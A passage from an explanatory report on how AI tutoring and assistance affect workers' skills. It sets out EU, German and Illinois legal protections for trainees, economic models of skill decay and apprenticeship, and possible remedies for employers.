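| Explanation of decisions based on those systems | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026, probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |
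| GDPR | Applies since May 2018 |

The right to an explanation covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. Lawmakers did not postpone this right, but the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, so a trainee who is denied a promotion today probably cannot use it.

She may not be able to use it later either. The high-risk duties will not cover a system that reached the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. According to the preamble to the amendments, one lawful sale exempts later copies of the same model. If the supplier sells its platform to one insurer in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged version to others. Suppliers update AI products often, so how long an exemption lasts will depend on which updates count as significant. Exempt systems must still comply with the ban on emotion recognition.

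The literacy duty is now weaker as well. Employers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient understanding of it. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reason is the burden on companies, particularly small ones.

### Consent, reuse and automated decisions

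The GDPR already applies to the platform in full. The 2026 amendments barely changed its rules, apart from a provision that lets companies, under strict conditions, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

The insurer needs a legal basis for collecting the trainees' answers. Consent will rarely provide one, because it has to be freely given, and a trainee who wants a promotion can hardly refuse her manager. For this reason, Europe's data protection authorities consider consent unlikely to be valid in most employment situations. Trainees can also withdraw consent at any time, which makes it impractical for a system that has to compare all twelve of them.

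Employers therefore usually rely on another basis, such as their legitimate interests. They then have to show that they need the data and that the workers' interests do not outweigh their own. An employer could probably justify scoring a trainee's exercises to decide what the trainee should practise next, but probably not keeping every wrong answer for ten years.

An employer that collected trainees' data for one purpose can use it for another only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, the trainees consent or a specific law allows it. The factors for judging compatibility include the link between the purposes, the context in which the employer collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the people concerned and any safeguards.

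Suppose the insurer told trainees that their answers would help them learn, and a year later uses them to choose whom to make redundant. This would almost certainly fail the GDPR's test for reusing data for a new purpose, because the consequences are severe and the trainees could not have expected it. It is harder to say whether the supplier may use the answers to train its next model. Removing names would help, and the trainees might lose nothing directly, unless the new model could assess claims without them. Once nobody can trace the data to a trainee, the GDPR gives her no claim to a share of what her expertise earns, because it protects information about identifiable people.

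The GDPR also generally gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human review, give their side and contest the result.

The insurer's argument that its manager decides is weaker if the manager always promotes the top two. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another party relies heavily on it. In a February 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that a person subject to such a decision can get an understandable explanation of how the company used their data.

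A decision is hard to classify when a manager reads the ranking, thinks about it for five minutes and usually agrees, because no rule sets out how much thought turns an automated decision into a human one. If five minutes is enough, the trainee can still request a copy of her scores, but until December 2027 she has no clear right under the GDPR or the AI Act to learn how they affected her promotion.

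These rules may change. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a separate law, which still had to go through the legislative process as of July. The proposal would make it easier for companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop AI.

### What a works council can do

The AI Act leaves existing duties to inform and consult workers in place, as Recital 92 confirms. In Germany, employees of all but the smallest businesses can elect a works council. The council represents them in dealings with management and has much more power over a workplace learning platform than any single trainee.

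Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not plan to use it that way. The council also has a say in general criteria for assessing staff and in how the company carries out training. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. When the council has to assess an AI system, the law presumes that it needs an outside expert, whom the employer pays.

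At the insurer, the council could agree to the exercises on condition that managers see only whether a trainee has completed the course. It could also insist on a separate promotion test, marked by two senior assessors, and a named person to hear complaints. These terms would deal with most of the problems in the example, and the council could negotiate them now rather than wait until December 2027.

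A works council's power has limits. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed. Many workplaces have no council because their employees have never elected one.

### The same platform in Illinois

Most American states have no general law on AI in employment, but Illinois regulates several parts of the example. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. The rule covers promotion and, unusually, selection for training or apprenticeship. Employers must also tell staff when they use AI for these decisions.

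Illinois therefore already requires notice about the ranking, while the AI Act's notice rule is a year away. But unlike the AI Act, the Illinois law gives a trainee no right to human oversight or an explanation, and it allows inaccurate scores as long as they are not discriminatory.

Illinois has no general ban on inferring emotions at work. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a private company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, which some engagement software would need. But the act expressly allows employers to make that consent a condition of employment, the kind of pressure that usually makes consent invalid under the GDPR. Employees can sue for $1,000 if the company broke the law negligently, or $5,000 if it did so intentionally or recklessly, without having to prove that they lost money.

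### Does any rule protect skill or human teaching?

An employer could comply with the AI Act and the GDPR while using a platform that does trainees' thinking for them. Even if the employer scored them fairly, protected their data and explained every decision, the trainees could finish the year unable to assess a claim alone.

The literacy duty concerns knowledge of AI, so a short course on how language models make mistakes might satisfy it even if nobody on the course could interpret an insurance policy. The oversight duty comes closer to requiring professional skill, because the person who checks the ranking must be competent. But one experienced assessor may be enough for a whole department, and the employer does not have to train her successor. The GDPR can give a trainee the right to have a person review a decision about her, but it does not entitle her to be taught by one.

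German law goes a little further. If an employer changes people's work so that their skills are no longer sufficient, the works council has a say in introducing training. This helps a claims assessor who has to learn to supervise AI, but it does not help her keep a skill the AI has taken over, because her job no longer formally requires it.

Apprentices are in a much stronger position. Under Germany's Vocational Training Act, a company that takes one on must teach the skills needed to qualify in the occupation. It must also either train the apprentice itself or appoint a trainer, and only people with suitable character and professional knowledge may do the training. A company could use the platform alongside that trainer but not in her place. The twelve graduates have ordinary employment contracts, so these rules don't apply to them.

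## What explains the differences between the cases

The table compares the cases on assisted performance, unaided skill and jobs. It leaves out Meta's recordings and the European rules because nobody has measured these outcomes for them.

| Case | What the AI does | Assisted performance | Unaided skill | Jobs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents | Suggests replies | Faster, mainly among novices | Faster than before during short outages | Not measured | Good on speed, weak on skill |
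| Programmers | Writes code | Far more code, few more releases | Lower after one session with a new library | Fewer young developers, cause disputed | Good on output, one small trial on skill |
| Patent lawyers | Rewrites and comments on drafts | Better | Seniors better, juniors no average gain | Not measured | Randomised, but very few juniors |
| Endoscopists | Marks possible polyps | Usually better | Lower in Poland, no clear loss in Norway or Japan | Every examination still needs a doctor | Few doctors, no control groups |
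| People practising | Gives answers, examples or explanations | Usually better | Often lower after answers, higher after good examples | Not measured | Randomised, but only hours of practice |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Varies | Not measured | Not measured | 19% below less exposed jobs | Large records, cause disputed |
| Radiologists | Flags findings | Mixed | Hardly studied | Shortage | Good on jobs, weak on AI's role |
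| Translators | Translates, or drafts for a person to correct | Cheaper | Not measured | Fewer jobs, lower pay | Moderate |

The outcomes in the jobs column depend mostly on how much of the work still needs a person and how much more of it customers buy when the price falls. The outcomes in the skill column are harder to explain. People seem to keep or gain skill when they know enough to judge the AI's output and keep doing the part of the work that exercises their judgement. This doesn't explain why an employer would let a valuable skill decay, a question several economists have tried to answer with models.

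### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, describe a worker who delegates a share *u* of her work to AI. Her output is

output = (1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*.

*S* is both her unaided skill and her output without AI. The first term is the work she does herself. In the second term, *α* is the part of the AI's contribution that is the same for every user, *β* measures how much the AI's contribution depends on her skill, and *γ* reduces the benefit as she delegates tasks less suited to AI.

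Take the invented values *α* = 0.6, *β* = 0.7 and *γ* = 0.4. A worker with a skill of 1 does best by delegating 37.5% of her work:

0.625 × 1 + (0.6 + 0.7 − 0.15) × 0.375 = 1.056.

The professional's best output with AI is nearly 6% more than the 1 she would produce without it. But if her skill decays to 0.8, that output falls to 0.881. The gain disappears once her skill has fallen by about 6%.

Caosun and Aral assume that skill grows with practice and fades with delegation. If full practice would keep her skill at 1, it changes each year by

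*κ*(1 − *u* − *S*),

where *κ* is the speed of learning and forgetting. Someone who always delegates half of her work therefore ends up with half of her potential skill. In the example, the worker also delegates more as she gets worse, because the AI's help is now worth more relative to her own effort. If her manager always chooses the share that maximises today's output, she ends up delegating 60% of her work, with a skill of 0.4 and an output of 0.544. With *κ* = 0.3, the value in most of the paper's illustrations, the initial gain is gone after about seven months.

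Caosun and Aral call a long-run loss like this a trap only if it leaves the worker worse off over her career than if AI had never arrived. In their model, that cannot happen when she decides for herself and looks ahead, because she can always choose not to use the tool. It can happen when a manager who looks less far ahead decides for her, or when her skill has value to her that the firm ignores, such as the ability to change jobs.

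The invented values produce a severe case. With *κ* = 0.3, only someone who valued output a year from now at less than half of today's would let a fully skilled worker start using this tool. Caosun and Aral give a milder example. A manager with a three-year horizon has AI do 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. Under the manager's policy, the worker ends up with about 75% of her potential skill instead of 86%.

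The formulas also show when the long-run loss disappears. For a worker whose potential skill is 1, delegating a little raises output today if *α* + *β* is more than 1. It raises output permanently only if *α* + *β* is more than 2, because her skill falls as she practises less. In the example the sum is 1.3, so the gain is temporary. Delegating everything raises long-run output if *α* − *γ* is more than 1, meaning the AI alone outperforms a fully skilled person. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real job.

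The model assumes that delegation always reduces skill and does not account for AI that teaches. It therefore cannot explain why support agents were faster during outages than before they had the tool, or why senior patent lawyers got better at reviewing drafts. Caosun and Aral acknowledge this limit and add that people may gain new skills, such as system design, while they lose old ones.

It does offer a reason why the same tool might widen the gap between juniors and seniors. When AI helps the least skilled workers most, they delegate the most work to it, learn the least and come to need it more. In one of the paper's examples, workers who start with less than about a third of their potential skill end up with no skill, while everyone who starts above that level reaches full potential. The patent trial's results suggest such a split but cannot confirm it.

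### Why a firm may let skills decay

AI saves money this quarter, while the cost of lost skill may come after the manager has moved on. Output rises at first whether or not workers are losing skill, so the early gains can't show which is happening. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole organisations. In its simulations without apprenticeships, the savings a manager sees are worth more than ten times the measurable later costs, when both are discounted at the manager's rate. The remaining costs do not appear in any accounts the manager is responsible for.

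Trained workers can also leave. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that a firm will not pay to teach skills useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. If every firm in an industry relies on the others to train juniors, they will all run short of seniors. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) calls this a coordination failure that no firm can solve alone.

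*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Keeping a worker involved lowers output today but gives the firm someone who can take over when the AI fails. If workers cannot leave, the firm involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and cost the least to bring up to a useful standard.

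When workers can change employers, a firm may lose the skill it paid for, which discourages it from training anyone. But a job that teaches more also attracts better applicants, particularly if salary bands prevent firms from competing on pay. In the model, this incentive to attract applicants favours people who are already highly skilled, because extra skill raises their future wages most. Competition for staff may therefore protect skills in general but still leave beginners with less practice.

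A firm that regrets adopting AI may find it hard to go back. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, simulates people who copy their more successful peers. If expert work is worth 1, a group of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But in one of the main examples, once everyone depends on AI, working without it spreads again only if the value of AI-assisted work drops below about 0.32. People who stop using AI have to relearn their skill first, and they are less successful in the meantime, so others are less likely to copy them. A temporary period of cheap AI could therefore make people dependent on it long afterwards.

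### How juniors pay for their training

Juniors in the professions have long done routine work in return for training, which gets round Becker's problem. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, notes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. AI threatens that income, as it does in patent work.

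Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when this bargain still holds. They find that training is at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a junior works unpaid for a senior and can leave at any time to sell what she has learned. A fully trained person produces *F* a year, and both people discount the future at a rate *r*. To keep the junior until year *T*, the senior has to teach slowly enough that leaving early never pays. Her output in year *t* can then be at most

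*F* × *e*^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)).

The senior collects this output throughout the training. Its total value, discounted to the start, is *F* × *T* × *e*^(−*rT*), which is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. At a discount rate of 20%, training lasts five years. The junior's output starts at *F*/*e*, about 37% of its final level. If AI alone can already produce more than that, her early work no longer compensates the senior for any training.

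For example, if a fully trained lawyer with AI produces work worth $300,000 a year, and a novice has to produce $100,000 to beat AI, the ratio is 3. That is above *e* (about 2.72), so training is safe. Suppose better AI raises these figures to $360,000 and $150,000. The lawyer is now more productive, but the ratio has fallen to 2.4. Below *e*, training gets shorter because the senior has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI could end it.

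In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between two effects of AI. AI raises the skill a junior needs to be useful, and it raises what she can eventually do. The outcome therefore depends on the occupation, which fits the cases better than a general prediction that apprenticeship will die. But the model assumes that juniors cannot pay money for training, and it leaves out firms' other reasons for hiring them, such as needing successors.

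### Could shared knowledge collapse?

Professionals also learn from what strangers have written down. When a programmer solves a rare fault and posts the solution on a public forum, most of the benefit goes to others. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model around this kind of by-product:

1. A good decision needs general knowledge of a subject and knowledge of the particular case.
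2. When people study a case, they learn about it and also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares.
3. AI gives them advice on the case directly, so they study less.
4. Decisions improve at first, but the shared knowledge stops growing and goes out of date.
5. With less general knowledge to build on, studying is less rewarding, and people do even less of it.

In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if AI is accurate enough and people readily cut back on learning. Without that knowledge, even good advice on individual cases becomes useless. People in the model are best off with moderately accurate AI. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the policy that follows from this, a temporary moratorium on the AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

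Activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow has fallen since people began asking AI instead, which supports the third step but does not show that knowledge is collapsing. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how far people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. It also criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, a criticism that gets stronger as AI makes more discoveries itself. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar relax that assumption in an extension, in which knowledge shrinks but does not vanish.

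The proposed cap on AI accuracy would be hard to defend in medicine, where a deliberately less accurate tool would harm today's patients. For professions, the more useful result is that knowledge erodes but survives where training is compulsory. Better sharing of what people learn also helps in every version of the model, and it doesn't require making AI less accurate.

### When losing a skill does no harm

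Relying on a tool does not always weaken related skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving. But those pupils still had mathematics lessons, while a trainee whose assistant drafts every contract may get no other practice in drafting.

Letting a skill go is reasonable if the tool rarely fails, people can tell when it has failed, and someone else or another tool can take over in time. Workers should also not need the skill to check the tool's work or to learn something harder. Suppose an insurer spends $25,000 a year on practice time so that ten people can still calculate annuities by hand. If the software breaks down for one day every two years, and a lost day costs $10,000, the skill saves $5,000 a year on average and is not worth keeping. But suppose the software makes a hidden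 mistake every two years that costs $200,000, and only someone who can do the calculation would notice. The skill then saves up to $100,000 a year.

The most awkward tools are those that rarely fail but have serious consequences when they do. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers learn partly by taking over when AI fails, so a more reliable tool gives them less practice. With the learning rates from one of their illustrations, a worker has to stay involved in 57% of the work to keep her skill if the tool fails 45% of the time, and in 86% if it fails 10% of the time. This quantifies Bainbridge's irony of automation, though the numbers are again invented.

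### What employers can do

Aviation is the main precedent for scheduling work without AI. In an alert called *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reported an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), it told airlines to train and assess manual flying and to encourage it on normal flights when conditions permit. Nuclear power has a stricter rule. According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of junior software engineers, American reactor operators must regularly practise emergencies on a simulator.

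These rules show that an industry can organise such practice, but not how much of it people need. The FAA advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, found that some airlines in Europe required full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible.

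Hand-flying may also be the wrong skill for other professions to copy. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a study led by Stephen Casner of NASA, airline pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Those tasks are closer to a lawyer's or programmer's work than steering is. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse. The study had only 16 pilots, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

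In Caosun and Aral's model, if the worker in the first example spent one day a week without AI, her skill would settle at 0.57 instead of 0.40, and her output at 0.66 instead of 0.54. Her output would still be well below 1, so a weekly practice day is no substitute for delegating less. Firms without a simulator could use closed cases for practice.

**Attempting before asking.** The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, according to Singh and colleagues. The rule is easy to adopt, and short experiments support it more directly than any other remedy. However, not all of the experiments support it, and no one has tested it over years of work.

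Caosun and Aral expect such a rule to reduce what AI contributes on its own and make results depend more on the worker. If *α* falls to 0.3 and *β* rises to 1, a fully skilled worker's best output is still 1.056. But if the manager maximises today's output, it eventually settles at 0.68 instead of 0.54. A manager who compared the two arrangements in the first month would see no difference. Employers probably have to impose the rule themselves because, as Brookings points out, a commercial assistant that withheld answers would lose users to one that gave them.

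Without a separate test of unaided skill, an employer cannot know whether the other remedies work, although testing does not by itself preserve the skill. Workers may not notice that they are losing a skill either, since Kewenig and colleagues observe that people can offload mental work without realising it. Caosun and Aral also suggest asking staff to explain their reasoning, and tying managers' bonuses to how their staff's skills develop over several years, though nobody seems to have tried the bonuses.

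Small firms will struggle to interpret the results. If a firm tests the same 20 people before and after a year with AI, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6, the margin of error on the average change is about 0.4 SD. A test of that size can detect a collapse in scores but not a slow decline, so small firms would do better to pool their results through a professional body. As with practice scores, they should keep the results out of promotion decisions.

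The case for paid junior posts rests almost entirely on theory. Kellogg Insight mentions public grants or loans for apprenticeships, and contracts under which trainees repay the firm by accepting lower pay for some years after training. The first option costs taxpayers money, and the second burdens people at the start of their careers. Rayo prefers to improve education so that graduates start work able to do more than AI can do alone, but the level they must reach rises every time AI improves.

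Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, propose a tax on the profits from automating existing tasks and a subsidy at the same rate for creating and maintaining new ones. They argue that firms ignore the learning they destroy when they automate tasks and the learning they make possible when they create new ones. They warn against a general tax on AI because it would also discourage the new tasks from which juniors could learn. A tax office would have trouble telling these two uses of AI apart, since a firm can use one coding agent for both.

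*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that automating entry-level work can slow the spread of tacit knowledge even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. The best experts need fewer juniors, so some beginners end up with weaker mentors and later pass on less themselves. A subsidy would therefore have to reward firms for placing juniors with their best people, not just for hiring them, and those people usually have the least time to teach.
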